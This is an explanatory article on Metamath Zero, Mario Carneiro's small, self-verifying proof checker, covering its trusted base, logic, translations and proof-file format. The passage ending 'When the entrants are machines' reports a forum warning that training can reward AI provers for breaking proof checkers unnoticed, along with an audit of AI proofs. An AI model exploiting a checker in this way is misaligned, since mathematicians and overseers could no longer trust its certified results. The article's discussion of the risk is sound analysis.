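# Metamath Zero: Mario Carneiro's design for a small proof checker that can be proved correct

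## What problem does Metamath Zero address, and what must its user trust?

Metamath Zero (MM0) is a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. Mario Carneiro started it in 2019 as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Carneiro aimed for a checker small enough for one person to read and formally proved correct down to the bytes of the running program. Carneiro's *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019), a short paper from July, modelled the processor, and Carneiro's *Metamath Zero* (2019), an October preprint, set out the whole system. A paper at CICM, a conference on computer mathematics, followed in July 2020, and a doctoral thesis, also titled *Metamath Zero*, in June 2022. Carneiro already knew the mainstream tools well. In 2017, as Hales recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started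 mathlib, the mathematical library of Lean, which is now the most popular system among mathematicians.

A formal proof spells out every step from the axioms, so that a machine can check each step against the rules of a logic. The program that does this is a proof checker, or verifier. A proof assistant is a much larger program that helps a person write the proof. Most well-known systems combine the two. Carneiro separates them for reasons he gives in the slides of a later talk, *Metamath and Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2023): people write a proof once but check it many times, and a good assistant is big and complex while a good checker is small. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish its theorem. A bug there can certify a false theorem, whereas a bug in the assistant only wastes the user's time.

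A checker can fail because its logic is unsound, meaning that its rules can prove a falsehood, or because the program implements sound rules incorrectly. In the preprint, Carneiro considers unsound logic the lesser worry because logicians have studied the standard systems closely. An implementation fault could be in the checker, the compiler that built it, the operating system, the firmware or the chip. The usual argument for trusting these components is social: they have run a great many programs, and nobody has noticed a problem apart from those already fixed. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a since-patched bug in Lean that let a bogus proof of that theorem appear as checked.

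MM0 adapts its logic from Metamath, a deliberately minimal proof language that Norman Megill developed in 1990. Metamath's largest library, set.mm, derives mathematics from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It held over 40,000 proofs by early 2023 and is MM0's main test data. Carneiro states MM0's correctness theorem in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, which are much weaker than ZFC.

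### Penny, Victor and Robo-Victor

The thesis explains the problem with a story. Penny has proved a theorem and wants Victor, who is interested but busy, to believe it. The proof is too long to read. Carneiro has in mind cases like the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved with a computer in 1976. Even its simplified proof has 633 configurations to check. At some point in such a list, a human reader stops checking and assumes the next hundred cases are probably fine because Penny is conscientious.

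Penny therefore writes the proof for Robo-Victor, a machine that can check a million cases without getting tired. When Robo-Victor accepts the proof, Victor learns only that a machine has accepted it. Penny still has to show him that the machine checks proofs correctly and that she hasn't rigged it to deceive him.

This is still an improvement, because the claim that Robo-Victor reads carefully doesn't depend on T or its million cases. It is a claim about one program, so settling it once settles it for every later proof. In slides for the thesis, Carneiro (2022) leaves Victor with two jobs. Victor must become convinced that Robo-Victor is a valid checker, and must read the statement that Robo-Victor checked and confirm that it expresses T. Robo-Victor stands for the MM0 verifier, Penny for anyone who writes MM0 proofs, and Victor for an outside auditor. Carneiro himself is "Meta-Penny", who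 has to give Victor the argument that Robo-Victor is a valid checker.

The requirements for a checker follow from Victor's situation. Victor has to read the code, so it should be short, clear and well documented. He has to run it, so it should be fast, though not extremely fast, because people can use a slow trusted checker to verify a faster one. He also has to see what Penny proved, so the statement should be readable and impossible to confuse with a different theorem. According to Carneiro, a surprising number of proof assistants fail this test. Finally, Penny needs to be able to express theorems from any other proof system, a requirement that is easy to meet because almost every practical logic can model the others.

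The existing systems fell short of this standard. Carneiro judged the checking cores of Coq, Lean and Isabelle so complex that building a verified verifier for them would be nearly impossible. HOL4 had a verified compiler to build on, but the bootstrap was very resource-intensive. HOL Light has a simple core, but its soundness depends on OCaml's type system, which HOL Light's self-verification does not check. Metamath is also simple, but it has no support for proving things about programs.

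### A checker that checks itself

"Robo-Victor never accepts a bad proof" is a mathematical statement, so Penny could write a formal proof of it and hand that proof to Robo-Victor. This plan to have the MM0 verifier check a proof of its own correctness is called the bootstrap.

In the x86 paper, Carneiro raises the objection that using a checker to prove itself correct is circular. If the checker has a bug, someone can exploit it to prove that the checker has none. Anyone who uses checker A to prove checker B correct must trust A, even when A and B are the same program. In his thesis, Carneiro compares the self-check to a suspect asserting their own truthfulness.

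Carneiro concedes that the argument is circular, so people must eventually inspect the bootstrap directly. His preprint holds that the effectiveness of inspection is inversely proportional to the size of what is inspected, so the way to strengthen a bootstrap is to shrink it. A person should be able to read the verifier and the statement of its correctness theorem. The compiler and the correctness proof can be any length, since nobody needs to trust them. The machine's check adds to the human's, and because Victor (the human) and Robo-Victor (the machine) make completely different kinds of mistake, the two together are more reliable than either alone.

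This reply works well against honest mistakes. If the verifier contains an unnoticed memory error, an author who tries in good faith to prove the verifier correct will get stuck at a false step, unless the error makes the verifier accept that exact step. The proof also rules out errors introduced by the compiler, which a person reading the source code can't see, because the theorem is about the machine code and doesn't depend on the compiler.

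The self-check gives little protection against a dishonest author, who can build the proof around the flaw. The user must then rely on inspection or run the same proof through a checker that somebody else wrote. Writing another checker is realistic for so small a language, and the project page, Metamath Zero, mentions a few verifiers by other people, some of them unfinished. Neither method protects against contradictory axioms, from which even a perfect verifier will correctly accept proofs of false statements. Inspection also requires reading the statement of correctness, which has to include a model of the processor that took 1,095 lines in 2019. One person who knows both logic and x86 can do this, but it takes days.

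### How far down the proof goes

A proof that a checker is correct has to stop somewhere. The preprint lists five possible levels, from the most abstract to the most physical:

1. a logical rendering of the code;
2. the code itself, inside a logical rendering of the programming language;
3. the machine code, given a specification of the processor's instruction set;
4. the computer, down to its logic gates;
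5. the process that fabricates the chip, relative to an electrical or physical model.

MM0 aims to prove its checker correct at the level of machine code, for x86-64 processors running Linux. In theory the proof could extend all the way down to chip fabrication, but it would then hold only for chips made by that fabrication process. A proof about logic gates would hold only for one chip design, and manufacturers keep most consumer designs closed. A proof about machine code holds on any computer with the same instruction set, so a sceptic can repeat the check at home. Carneiro chose x86-64 over an open instruction set such as RISC-V because he needed only a freely available specification, and more people own x86-64 hardware. In the preprint, he allows that a different choice may be better in future.

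Stopping there leaves the processor, the firmware and Linux itself in the trusted base.

### The parts, and which of them the user trusts

A user writes proofs in MM1 (Metamath One), the project's proof assistant, and gets live feedback on errors. MM1 compiles the finished proofs into a binary proof file. The verifier reads that file and a short text specification, and reports success only if the proof file proves what the specification states.

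| Part | What it does | Must the user trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| MM1 | Helps write proofs and compiles them | No |
| Proof file (.mmb) | Holds the proofs, in binary | No |
| Specification file (.mm0) | States axioms, definitions and target theorems, in readable text | Yes |
| Verifier | Reads both files and accepts or rejects | Yes |
| Text display and reader | Show the specification faithfully; understand it | Yes |
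| Linux, firmware, processor | Run the verifier and keep other programs out of its memory | Yes |

Many proof assistants advertise a "small trusted kernel", the part of the program that does all the checking. Carneiro finds this too weak for a complete correctness proof. In an ordinary C++ program, a single operation with undefined behaviour can compromise the whole run, including the kernel, so the kernel's correctness depends on all the code around it. MM0's verifier is therefore an entire program that runs in its own process, isolated by the operating system's memory protection. This isolation is imperfect, since a parent process, for example, can give itself debugging permissions over the verifier. The verifier can do little to prevent this, so Carneiro assumes that no such interference occurs.

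The separation has one weakness, according to the preprint. MM1 can generate the specification file from the user's work, in which case an untrusted program produces a trusted file that perhaps nobody reads. For Peano Arithmetic, Carneiro wrote the specification by hand and kept it under version control next to the MM1 version. This makes any change to an axiom easy to notice, and the tools check that the two files still agree.

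### An open competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem

The preprint's running example of this arrangement is a competition to formally prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The organiser writes a specification file with the axioms, the natural numbers, exponentiation and the statement of the theorem, then invites anyone to submit proof files. Some entrants may act in bad faith, and some may send what Carneiro, in 2019, called "gigabytes-long machine learned proofs". If the verifier accepts an entry, the organiser wants to know, without reading the entry, that the theorem follows from the axioms in the specification file.

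This is a security requirement, about as strict as that for handling data from a malicious stranger on the internet. No proof file, however malformed, may make the verifier overwrite its own memory or leak the organiser's data. Carneiro complains that proof systems often contain convenience features from which someone could derive a contradiction, and that their designers excuse these because no reasonable person would use them. An organiser using such a system must either read the proofs after all or admit only entrants with a good reputation, which removes the reason for formalising the proofs.

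The specification file is the problem statement, so it contains only what a human must judge. Everything else, including the proofs, goes in a proof file that only the machine needs to read. Entrants may add their own definitions and lemmas to the proof file, because a proof may need concepts that the problem statement does not. Fermat's theorem, for example, takes a few lines to state, but its known proof uses modular forms, which the organiser has no reason to define. Entrants may not add axioms, since they could then simply assume something false, and for the same reason they may not add new primitive symbols or new sorts of object. Metamath cannot allow new definitions while forbidding new axioms, because its definitions are axioms. In MM0, a definition is a separate kind of declaration, an abbreviation that the verifier can unfold, so it adds no power to prove anything new about the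 old vocabulary.

The organiser can also leave a definition blank. An abstract definition names an operation without saying what it is, and the theorems after it say how it must behave. The thesis does this for "and" in a logic that has only "implies" and "not". The specification declares a ∧ b and then demands three theorems:

- a ∧ b → a
- a ∧ b → b
- a → (b → a ∧ b)

The proof file must supply a concrete definition, for example ¬(a → ¬b), and prove all three theorems. The specification is in effect a claim that some operation with these properties exists. Leaving out the definition is convenient but risky for whoever drafts the specification. If the organiser had listed only the first two theorems, an entrant could have defined a ∧ b as something always false, and both would hold trivially.

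Carneiro uses set.mm to estimate how much reading the split saves. The library has 29 times as many theorems as definitions, and its theorems are on average 4.7 times as long. The theorems are therefore 29 × 4.7 = 136.3 times as long in total as the definitions, so definitions make up 1 part in 137.3, or 0.73%, of the formal content. Removing the theorems removes the other 99.27%. This figure is for the whole library. A specification must still state its target theorems, but a single target rarely needs all the library's definitions.

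Carneiro expected that even in extreme cases a few thousand lines would hold everything from the axioms to the target, though he conceded that Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually easy to state. However, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that needs over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library. Stating the classification of finite simple groups takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Line counts in Lean don't carry over exactly to MM0, but in either system a human has to read the definitions and the statement. Short statements can also be wrong. The same post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it lets a, b and c all be zero.

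### When the entrants are machines

The machine-learned entry was hypothetical in 2019. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the proof has 13 million lines and took 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine it, but his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He needed temporary access, through Anthropic, to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In the story, this would mean that Victor could run Robo-Victor only on a computer that Penny provided.

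There are other examples. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results. According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of the OpenAI papers contains no statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

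AI authors also make it less far-fetched that a proof's author would try to fool the checker. On Lean Zulip (2025), the forum of Lean's users, one participant warned in May that training pipelines reward a model for breaking the proof checker, and that nobody would be notified when it did. Jason Rute replied that the worry was fair. The evidence so far is mild. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 proofs by two AI provers, found no gaps and no added axioms apart from some that express trust in Lean's compiler. Lean users need an extra check on the finished proof to learn this, while MM0's verifier rejects new axioms as part of its normal check.

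SafeVerify, a tool for such checks, compares a submitted Lean proof with a reference statement and confirms that the proof uses only the usual axioms, which is close to a small-scale version of the Fermat competition. In September 2025 Rute reported on Lean Zulip that Carneiro thought SafeVerify's code looked good and secure, but had pointed out that it trusts whatever the proof imports. An entrant could not exploit this with an MM0 proof file, because the verifier checks every added definition and lemma in the same run as the final theorem. Lean's developers pursue the same goal with several separate checkers. Lean (2026) lists four, written in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and a public site where anyone can submit another, so a false proof would have to get past several programs by different authors.

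## How does the logic work, and how do proofs move between MM0 and other systems?

MM0 takes its logic from the language Metamath, which has had independent checkers for years. In his thesis, Carneiro counts 17 of them, written in almost as many programming languages. They are easy to write because a Metamath checker essentially just substitutes expressions for variables.

A typical theorem of set.mm is

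∀x (φ → ψ) → (∀x φ → ∀x ψ)

In words: if φ implies ψ for every x, and φ holds for every x, then ψ holds for every x. All three letters are metavariables. φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and x stands for any variable that a formula can contain. To use the theorem, a proof gives an expression for each letter and the checker puts the expressions in. Replacing x by y, φ by ∀y φ, and ψ by x = y produces

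∀y (∀y φ → x = y) → (∀y ∀y φ → ∀y x = y)

This still has letters in it, so a later proof can fill them in again.

Some substitutions would turn a true statement into a false one, so a theorem can include disjointness conditions. The condition x # φ means that the expression replacing φ must not contain the variable replacing x. For any condition A # B, the checker pairs every variable in A's replacement with every variable in B's and confirms that the theorem being proved lists each pair as disjoint. Metamath has no built-in notion of a bound variable (one governed by a quantifier such as ∀x) or a free one (any other), and users define these notions inside the logic.

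When Carneiro announced MM0 to the Metamath mailing list in February 2019, he complained that much of the reasoning behind Metamath's soundness happens outside the checker, though he was careful to say that Metamath isn't wrong. The gaps he had in mind were in how Metamath handles strings, bundled theorems and definitions.

### Formulas as strings

A Metamath formula is a string of symbols. The checker compares strings without parsing them, which is safe as long as every string can be parsed in only one way. The parentheses in set.mm guarantee this. But a Metamath checker doesn't test whether a grammar is ambiguous, and no algorithm can decide this for every grammar.

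An appendix to the thesis derives a contradiction from a grammar without parentheses. In this grammar F (falsity) is a formula, and if p and q are formulas, so is p → q. The file has one axiom, p → q → p, which its author means as p → (q → p). It also has modus ponens, the rule that infers q from p → q and p. Three steps then prove F:

1. In the axiom, put F for p and F → F for q. The intended result is F → ((F → F) → F), which is true because falsity implies anything. The string is F → F → F → F.
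2. In the axiom, put F for both letters. The result is F → F → F, meaning F → (F → F), which is also true.
3. Apply modus ponens with F → F → F as p and F as q. The rule asks for the string p → q, which is F → F → F → F, and the string p, which is F → F → F. The proof has both, so the checker accepts F.

The modus ponens step treats F → F → F → F as (F → (F → F)) → F, which is false because its left side is true and its right side is false. The checker can't detect the change of meaning because the string stays the same.

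MM0 stores expressions as trees. The tree for F → ((F → F) → F) has a bare F on its left branch, while the tree for (F → (F → F)) → F has a whole implication there. They don't match, and the proof fails. (Strictly, the trees are graphs, because the verifier can store a repeated part once and share it.)

An MM0 verifier needs a parser to turn the specification file's readable notation into trees. Carneiro's first draft avoided the need for one by stating each formula twice, in ordinary notation and as a nested list. Readers on the mailing list disliked the repetition, and the finished language has only the ordinary notation, with numbered precedence levels for operators. A confusing notation can still mislead a human about what a theorem says, but no one can exploit it in a proof.

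### One theorem, several meanings

One axiom of set.mm is ∃x x = y, "there is an x equal to y", with no requirement that x and y be different variables. If they are different, the axiom means that something equals y. If they are the same, it becomes ∃x x = x, which means that something equals itself. Both are true, but the axiom combines two statements of ordinary logic into one, which Carneiro calls bundling.

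Three such variables give five cases: all different, all the same, or exactly one of the three pairs the same. For n variables, the number of cases is the nth Bell number, which counts the ways to sort n things into groups. It is 1, 2, 5, 15 and 52 for one to five variables, and 115,975 for ten.

Bundling lets Metamath's users cover several cases with one theorem. It is a nuisance for anyone translating proofs out of Metamath, because most logics treat variables with different names as different, and a translator may have to write out every case. People rarely write heavily bundled theorems, and set.mm's contributors have reduced the bundling in some axioms. Metamath's *mmnotes.txt* (2020), for example, explains how to weaken the equality axiom, x = y → (x = z → y = z), by requiring x and y to be distinct.

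MM0 removes bundling by requiring that distinct names always stand for distinct variables. Its version of the axiom is ∃x x = a, where a is any term that doesn't contain x.

### Definitions that no checker examines

Because Metamath's definitions are axioms, a standard checker accepts them without examination. To define ∃!x φ, "exactly one x satisfies φ", set.mm introduces the new symbol and then adds

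∃!x φ ↔ ∃y ∀x (φ ↔ x = y)

on condition that y differs from x and does not occur in φ. The right-hand side says that there is some y such that φ holds of x exactly when x is y.

If the author forgets to keep y out of φ, someone can choose "x = y and y = 0" as φ. The right-hand side then means that, for some y, every x satisfies "x = y and y = 0" exactly when x = y. This is true, since y can be 0. The axiom therefore gives ∃!x (x = y and y = 0), where y is free and could be any number. But such an x exists only if y is 0, so the axiom implies that every number is 0.

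Almost all of set.mm's definitions follow a strict pattern that rules out such mistakes. Only one of the 17 verifiers, mmj2, checks for this pattern, and the official Metamath rules don't require the check, so anyone relying on set.mm is relying on more than a standard Metamath check.

MM0 makes the check part of the logic. A definition lists its arguments and any extra variables, called dummies, such as y. The verifier checks that the body binds every dummy and leaves free only names that the definition's declared result may depend on. A proof can then unfold the definition by replacing ∃!x φ with its body, but the dummy names must differ from each other and not clash with the arguments. Unfolding ∃!x (x = y and y = 0) with y as the dummy is therefore illegal. Using z instead gives ∃z ∀x ((x = y and y = 0) ↔ x = z), which correctly holds only when y is 0.

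### The rules of MM0

An MM0 theory begins by declaring sorts, such as wff for formulas and nat for numbers. Every expression has exactly one sort and can replace only a variable of that sort. Only expressions whose sort is marked as provable can be asserted as theorems, so a formula can be a theorem but a number can't.

MM0 has two kinds of variable, names and metavariables. A quantifier can bind a name, such as x, and only another name can replace it. Otherwise someone could put 0 for x in ∀x x < x + 1 and get ∀0 0 < 0 + 1, which is nonsense. A metavariable, such as φ, stands for any expression of its sort, and no quantifier can bind it. Its declaration lists the names it may depend on, so `φ : wff x` declares a formula that may mention x, and `φ : wff` declares one that may not. Metamath does the reverse and lists the pairs of variables whose replacements must not share a variable.

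Term constructors build larger expressions. For example, implication takes two formulas, and the universal quantifier takes a name x and a formula that may depend on x, and binds x in that formula. Definitions work like constructors that a proof can unfold. Axioms and theorems are both rules with a list of hypotheses (possibly empty) and a conclusion, but a theorem also needs a proof.

Each step of a proof can only cite one of the theorem's own hypotheses, replace a statement with one that differs only by unfolding definitions, or apply an axiom or earlier theorem with a substitution. The author of a theory declares modus ponens as an axiom, which the verifier treats like any other, so MM0 can also support logics that lack it.

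Two quantifier axioms in the preprint, by Carneiro, show what a declared dependency permits:

| Axiom | Variables | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| all_mono | P and Q may depend on x | ∀x (P → Q) → (∀x P → ∀x Q) |
| all_vacuous | p may not depend on x | p → ∀x p |

In all_mono, P can be a formula about x, such as x < 2, but p in all_vacuous cannot. If p were x = 0, the axiom would mean that when x is 0, every number is 0.

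The verifier enforces this by checking a side condition each time a proof applies a theorem. Let V(e) be the set of names that appear in an expression e, where a metavariable counts as containing the names it may depend on. Suppose the theorem has a name x and another variable v with x ∉ V(v). If the proof replaces x by the name y and v by the expression e, then y must not be in V(e). When v is also a name, the proof must therefore replace x and v by different names. The verifier has nothing to check for all_mono, because P and Q may both depend on x.

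V(e) includes bound occurrences, which makes the rule stricter than the one in logic textbooks. The textbook rule would allow ∀x x = x as p in all_vacuous, since x is not free there. MM0's verifiers reject it, so the person writing the proof must first rename the bound variable to get ∀y y = y. The thesis states the rule using free occurrences but explains that the verifiers apply the stricter version. The stricter test is safe because an expression that doesn't contain x at all can't contain it free. It also loses no theorems, provided the theory's axioms allow users to rename bound variables.

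Carneiro's main reason for the strict rule is speed. This check runs in the verifier's busiest loop, which may repeat millions of times on a large library, and V(e) is quicker to compute than the set of free names. Few theorems need renaming, and the proof assistant can generate the extra steps for those that do. The strict rule also accepts only substitutions that Metamath would accept, which makes translation simpler. Free names are also harder to specify. *Metamath Zero's definition of free variables in an expression* (Cha, 2025) questioned a condition in the thesis's definition, and Carneiro agreed that its notation was slightly imprecise.

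### From Metamath into MM0

Carneiro's translator converts all of set.mm to MM0, and the verifier checks the result in about a fifth of a second. Most of the changes are cosmetic. The translator infers most of the dependencies from Metamath's disjointness conditions, but the Metamath file needs some extra annotation showing which constructors bind which variables.

The main logical change in translating from Metamath to MM0 is unbundling. If a Metamath theorem mentions x and y without requiring them to be distinct, the translator may have to produce two theorems, one for distinct x and y and one in which they are the same. The theorem ∀x x = y → ∀y y = x needs both, while x = y → (y = z → x = z) needs only one because no quantifier binds any of its variables. The translator therefore makes them metavariables, which are allowed to be the same.

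In the 2022 thesis, the translator still imported definitions as axioms, though Carneiro planned to make it recognise them and convert them into real MM0 definitions. Until it does, a successful check shows that set.mm's theorems follow from the ZFC axioms together with every definitional axiom in the library. MM0's own check on definitions doesn't cover these definitional axioms. The project also has a hand-written MM0 version of set.mm's axioms, but in July 2026 Carneiro still listed its matching proof file as work in progress on the project page.

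### From MM0 to higher-order logic and Lean

Many proof assistants, including HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, use higher-order logic (HOL), in which variables can stand for functions and predicates. This makes it easy to express MM0's dependencies. A metavariable that may depend on x becomes a function that takes x as its input. In a reply to Perdue (2019), in *Translation from MM0 / MM to HOL*, Carneiro takes the rule of generalization through both stages. The rule allows a proof to conclude ∀x φ once it has proved φ:

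| System | Form of the rule |
|---|---|
| Metamath | from φ, infer ∀x φ |
| MM0 | for a name x and φ : wff x, from φ infer all x φ |
| HOL | ∀φ : var → wff, (∀x : var, ⊢ φ x) ⇒ ⊢ all (λx : var, φ x) |

Here λx means "the function that takes x to", and ⊢ marks a statement as provable in the original theory. The symbol ∀ is HOL's own quantifier, while "all" is the translated theory's quantifier, which becomes an operation on functions. In all_vacuous, p has no dependencies, so it becomes a plain formula rather than a function. HOL's types prevent p from varying with x, so the translation needs no separate side condition. It does need every sort that supplies dummy variables to have at least one member.

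Carneiro's tools convert this form into files for Lean and for OpenTheory, an exchange format that several HOL systems can read. The OpenTheory version is roughly 30 times larger, which Carneiro attributes to limitations of OpenTheory's axiom system. He suggests that translating directly into each HOL system might work better.

The main demonstration is Dirichlet's theorem, which says that if A and N have no common factor, infinitely many primes leave the same remainder as A when divided by N. For example, infinitely many primes end in 7. Carneiro (2016) proved it in set.mm, in *Theorem dirith*, and by June 2019 he had carried it into Lean. The statement needed work as well as the proof, because set.mm builds the natural numbers out of sets while Lean defines them as a separate type. Carneiro built a model of ZFC inside Lean and proved that the two kinds of natural number correspond exactly.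 This was fairly easy because both libraries already contained the universal property of the natural numbers, which determines them up to such a correspondence. He then restated divisibility, greatest common divisors and "infinitely many" in Lean's terms, so that the final theorem reads like ordinary Lean.

Raw translations don't read that way. In 2019 Carneiro called their variable names "kind of garbage", and they had no mathematical notation. Loeffler and Stoll later gave Lean's library a native proof of Dirichlet's theorem while developing the theory around it, as described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Carneiro's translation had supplied the theorem years earlier, but the library's users also need the surrounding theory in a form they can build on.

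Work in the other direction is less advanced. Carneiro began a translator from HOL Zero, a small HOL system, to bring in the proofs of Flyspeck, the project that formalised Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres. The translator's page, *hz to mm0*, describes it as work in progress. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry, *HOL Zero to Metamath Zero translator*, lists it as created on 1 July 2021 and, as of early 2024, last changed on 31 August 2021. Most of the translators out of MM0 are part of an older Haskell program that Carneiro has deprecated.

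### Could provers vouch for each other?

Carneiro ultimately hopes that translation could let proof checkers confirm one another's correctness. If each of n systems had to prove all n systems correct, including itself, that would require writing n² proofs, or 25 for five systems.

Translating proofs between systems reduces the work of proving their checkers correct. Suppose system A contains a proof that A's checker is correct. Translating that proof into system B gives a proof in B that A's checker is correct, with no new mathematics. Translations can also be chained, so not every pair of systems needs its own translator. If MM0 served as the hub for four other systems, eight one-way translators would connect all five. Five correctness proofs, one for each checker, would then replace the 25 needed to prove every checker correct separately in every system.

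Nobody has to trust the translators, because the receiving system checks every proof it gets. A person still has to confirm that the translated statement means the same thing, which took real effort for Dirichlet's theorem. The receiving theory must also be strong enough. A proof that uses Lean's full strength, for example, has no direct translation into Peano Arithmetic. A correctness proof in Peano Arithmetic should be easy to move to other systems, since the main foundations can all express ordinary arithmetic.

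Agreement between checkers also doesn't show that the axioms are sound. If a translator copies contradictory axioms into another system as axioms, the translated theory is contradictory too. A translation is more informative when the receiving system can prove the axioms. Carneiro's model of ZFC in Lean is meant to make this possible, and he describes such a translation as a short-term substitute for a soundness proof.

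Carneiro had already taken a more direct approach for Metamath. His *Models for Metamath* (2016) defines what it means for a Metamath theory to have a model and proves that Metamath's version of ZFC has one. MM0 has a similar soundness theorem, but he calls its models "rather unstructured". He also knows of a simpler kind of model, but it is incomplete, meaning that a statement can hold in every such model and still be unprovable in MM0.

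Either approach has to assume something else. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so any proof that it has a model must use assumptions beyond ZFC. The translation into Lean also relies on such assumptions. When Pitkänen (2025), in *Reverse mathematics and Dirichlet's theorem(Arithmetic prog)*, asked what axioms Dirichlet's theorem requires, Violeta Hernández replied that Lean's theory is slightly stronger than ZFC. A model of ZFC in Lean will therefore reassure someone who already trusts Lean, but not someone who doubts ZFC itself.

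## How does the verifier check large proofs so quickly?

The MM0 verifier is fast because the program that writes the proof file has already done most of the computation. Carneiro designed the file around two rules. "Avoid search" means that the file states everything a checker might otherwise have to work out, such as which expression replaces each variable. "Don't repeat yourself" means that an expression the proof uses many times appears in the file only once. Carneiro likens the file to a powerful but untrusted oracle. The file supplies a hint at every step, and the verifier only has to test it.

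Formulas that repeat their parts can grow exponentially. Let e₁ be e₀ → e₀, let e₂ be e₁ → e₁, and so on up to e₃₀. Written out in full, e₃₀ contains 2³⁰ copies of e₀, which is over a billion. If each formula is instead stored as a record that points to the previous one, thirty small records are enough.

Carneiro has practical reasons to care about speed. Proofs about programs tend to be long, and storing earlier results to save time would mean trusting the program that stores them. A check that takes under a second could even run every time a computer starts, to confirm a proof that its operating system is correct.

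### What is in the proof file?

The file consists of a short header, a table of terms, a table of theorems, and a list of declarations that contains the proofs, in that order. The term table holds the type of every constructor and definition, and the theorem table holds the statement of every axiom and theorem. The verifier goes through the declarations once, from start to finish, without first converting the file into another form.

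Proofs refer to theorems by number, so the verifier finds a statement with a single lookup. The names are in an index at the end of the file, which the verifier reads only when it has an error to report. The verifier also counts the sorts, terms and theorems it has accepted so far. A proof can only use numbers below the current count, so no theorem can depend on itself or on a later one.

For each public declaration, the verifier reads the next statement in the specification file and checks that the two match. The documentation of Carneiro's own verifier, *mm0-c*, warns against switching this comparison off, because the verifier could then accept a file that correctly proves something trivial instead of the target theorem.

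While checking a proof, the verifier uses three areas of memory:

- The store holds every expression that the proof builds. Entries never change, and the verifier clears the store after each proof.
- The stack holds the expressions and proved statements that the next instructions will use.
- The heap is a numbered list of expressions and proved statements that the proof will need again.

The stack and heap contain only addresses in the store. The store holds each expression e with its sort and its set of names, V(e). The format stores this set as 55 bits, one for each name, so a single operation on a 64-bit word can test whether two expressions share a name. This representation limits the number of bound variables to 55. Set.mm needs only 26, but computer-generated proofs may need more than 55, according to the documentation.

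### One proof, instruction by instruction

Carneiro's example is a theorem called a1i: from a, infer b → a. Its proof uses two axioms:

- a1: a → (b → a)
- mp (modus ponens): from a → b and a, infer b

In MM1, the author writes only `(mp a1 h)`, which applies modus ponens to a1 and the hypothesis h, here a. MM1 works out what to substitute for each letter:

`(mp a (im b a) (a1 a b) h)`

Here `im b a` means b → a. The letter a in modus ponens stays as a, while the letter b becomes b → a. MM1 then adds the conclusion of each step, which is a → (b → a) for a1 and b → a for modus ponens. The formula b → a now appears three times: as a substitution, inside the conclusion of a1, and as the conclusion of modus ponens. To remove the repetition, the compiler numbers each distinct part and builds the larger parts from the smaller ones:

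| Item | What it is | Items it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the letter a | none |
| 1 | the letter b | none |
| 2 | the hypothesis h | none |
| 3 | the formula b → a | 1 and 0 |
| 4 | the formula a → (b → a) | 0 and 3 |
| 5 | the step that applies a1 | 0, 1 and 4 |
| 6 | the step that applies modus ponens | 0, 2, 5, and 3 twice |

The proof uses items 4, 5 and 6 only once each, so the compiler writes them out where they occur. It saves item 3, the formula b → a, for later use. The resulting proof needs five kinds of instruction:

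- Ref copies a numbered item from the heap to the top of the stack.
- Term takes a constructor's arguments off the stack and puts the new expression there.
- Save copies the top of the stack into the next free heap slot.
- Hyp takes an expression off the stack, records it as a hypothesis and puts it on the heap as a proved statement.
- Thm applies an axiom or an earlier theorem.

The heap starts with a in slot 0 and b in slot 1. In the table, ⊢ marks a proved statement.

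| Step | Instruction | Stack afterwards, with the top on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ref 0 | a |
| 2 | Hyp | empty (⊢ a goes into slot 2) |
| 3 | Ref 0 | a |
| 4 | Ref 1 | a; b |
| 5 | Ref 0 | a; b; a |
| 6 | Ref 1 | a; b; a; b |
| 7 | Ref 0 | a; b; a; b; a |
| 8 | Term im | a; b; a; b → a |
| 9 | Save | no change (b → a goes into slot 3) |
| 10 | Term im | a; b; a → (b → a) |
| 11 | Thm a1 | ⊢ a → (b → a) |
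| 12 | Ref 2 | ⊢ a → (b → a); ⊢ a |
| 13 | Ref 0 | ⊢ a → (b → a); ⊢ a; a |
| 14 | Ref 3 | ⊢ a → (b → a); ⊢ a; a; b → a |
| 15 | Ref 3 | ⊢ a → (b → a); ⊢ a; a; b → a; b → a |
| 16 | Thm mp | ⊢ b → a |

Carneiro's thesis prints the same sixteen instructions in an order that doesn't quite work. That order builds a → b where the proof needs b → a, and it puts the arguments of modus ponens below the proved hypotheses instead of above them. The order in the table follows the rules in *The MMB file format*, the project's description of proof files. Under its encoding, an instruction takes one byte, plus a second if it carries a number from 1 to 255, so the proof fits in 22 bytes.

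### Matching a theorem's statement

At steps 11 and 16 the verifier has to confirm that the axiom really gives the stated conclusion. Each entry in the theorem table has a second list of instructions for this purpose, called the unify stream. It describes the conclusion first and then the hypotheses in reverse order. For modus ponens it is:

URef 1, UHyp, URef 0, UHyp, UTerm im, URef 0, URef 1

Before running these instructions at step 16, the verifier takes the top three items off the stack. They are the conclusion, b → a, and the two substitutions, which are a for letter 0 and b → a for letter 1. The check then goes as follows:

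1. URef 1 confirms that the conclusion is the substitution for letter 1.
2. UHyp takes ⊢ a off the stack, and URef 0 confirms that it is the substitution for letter 0.
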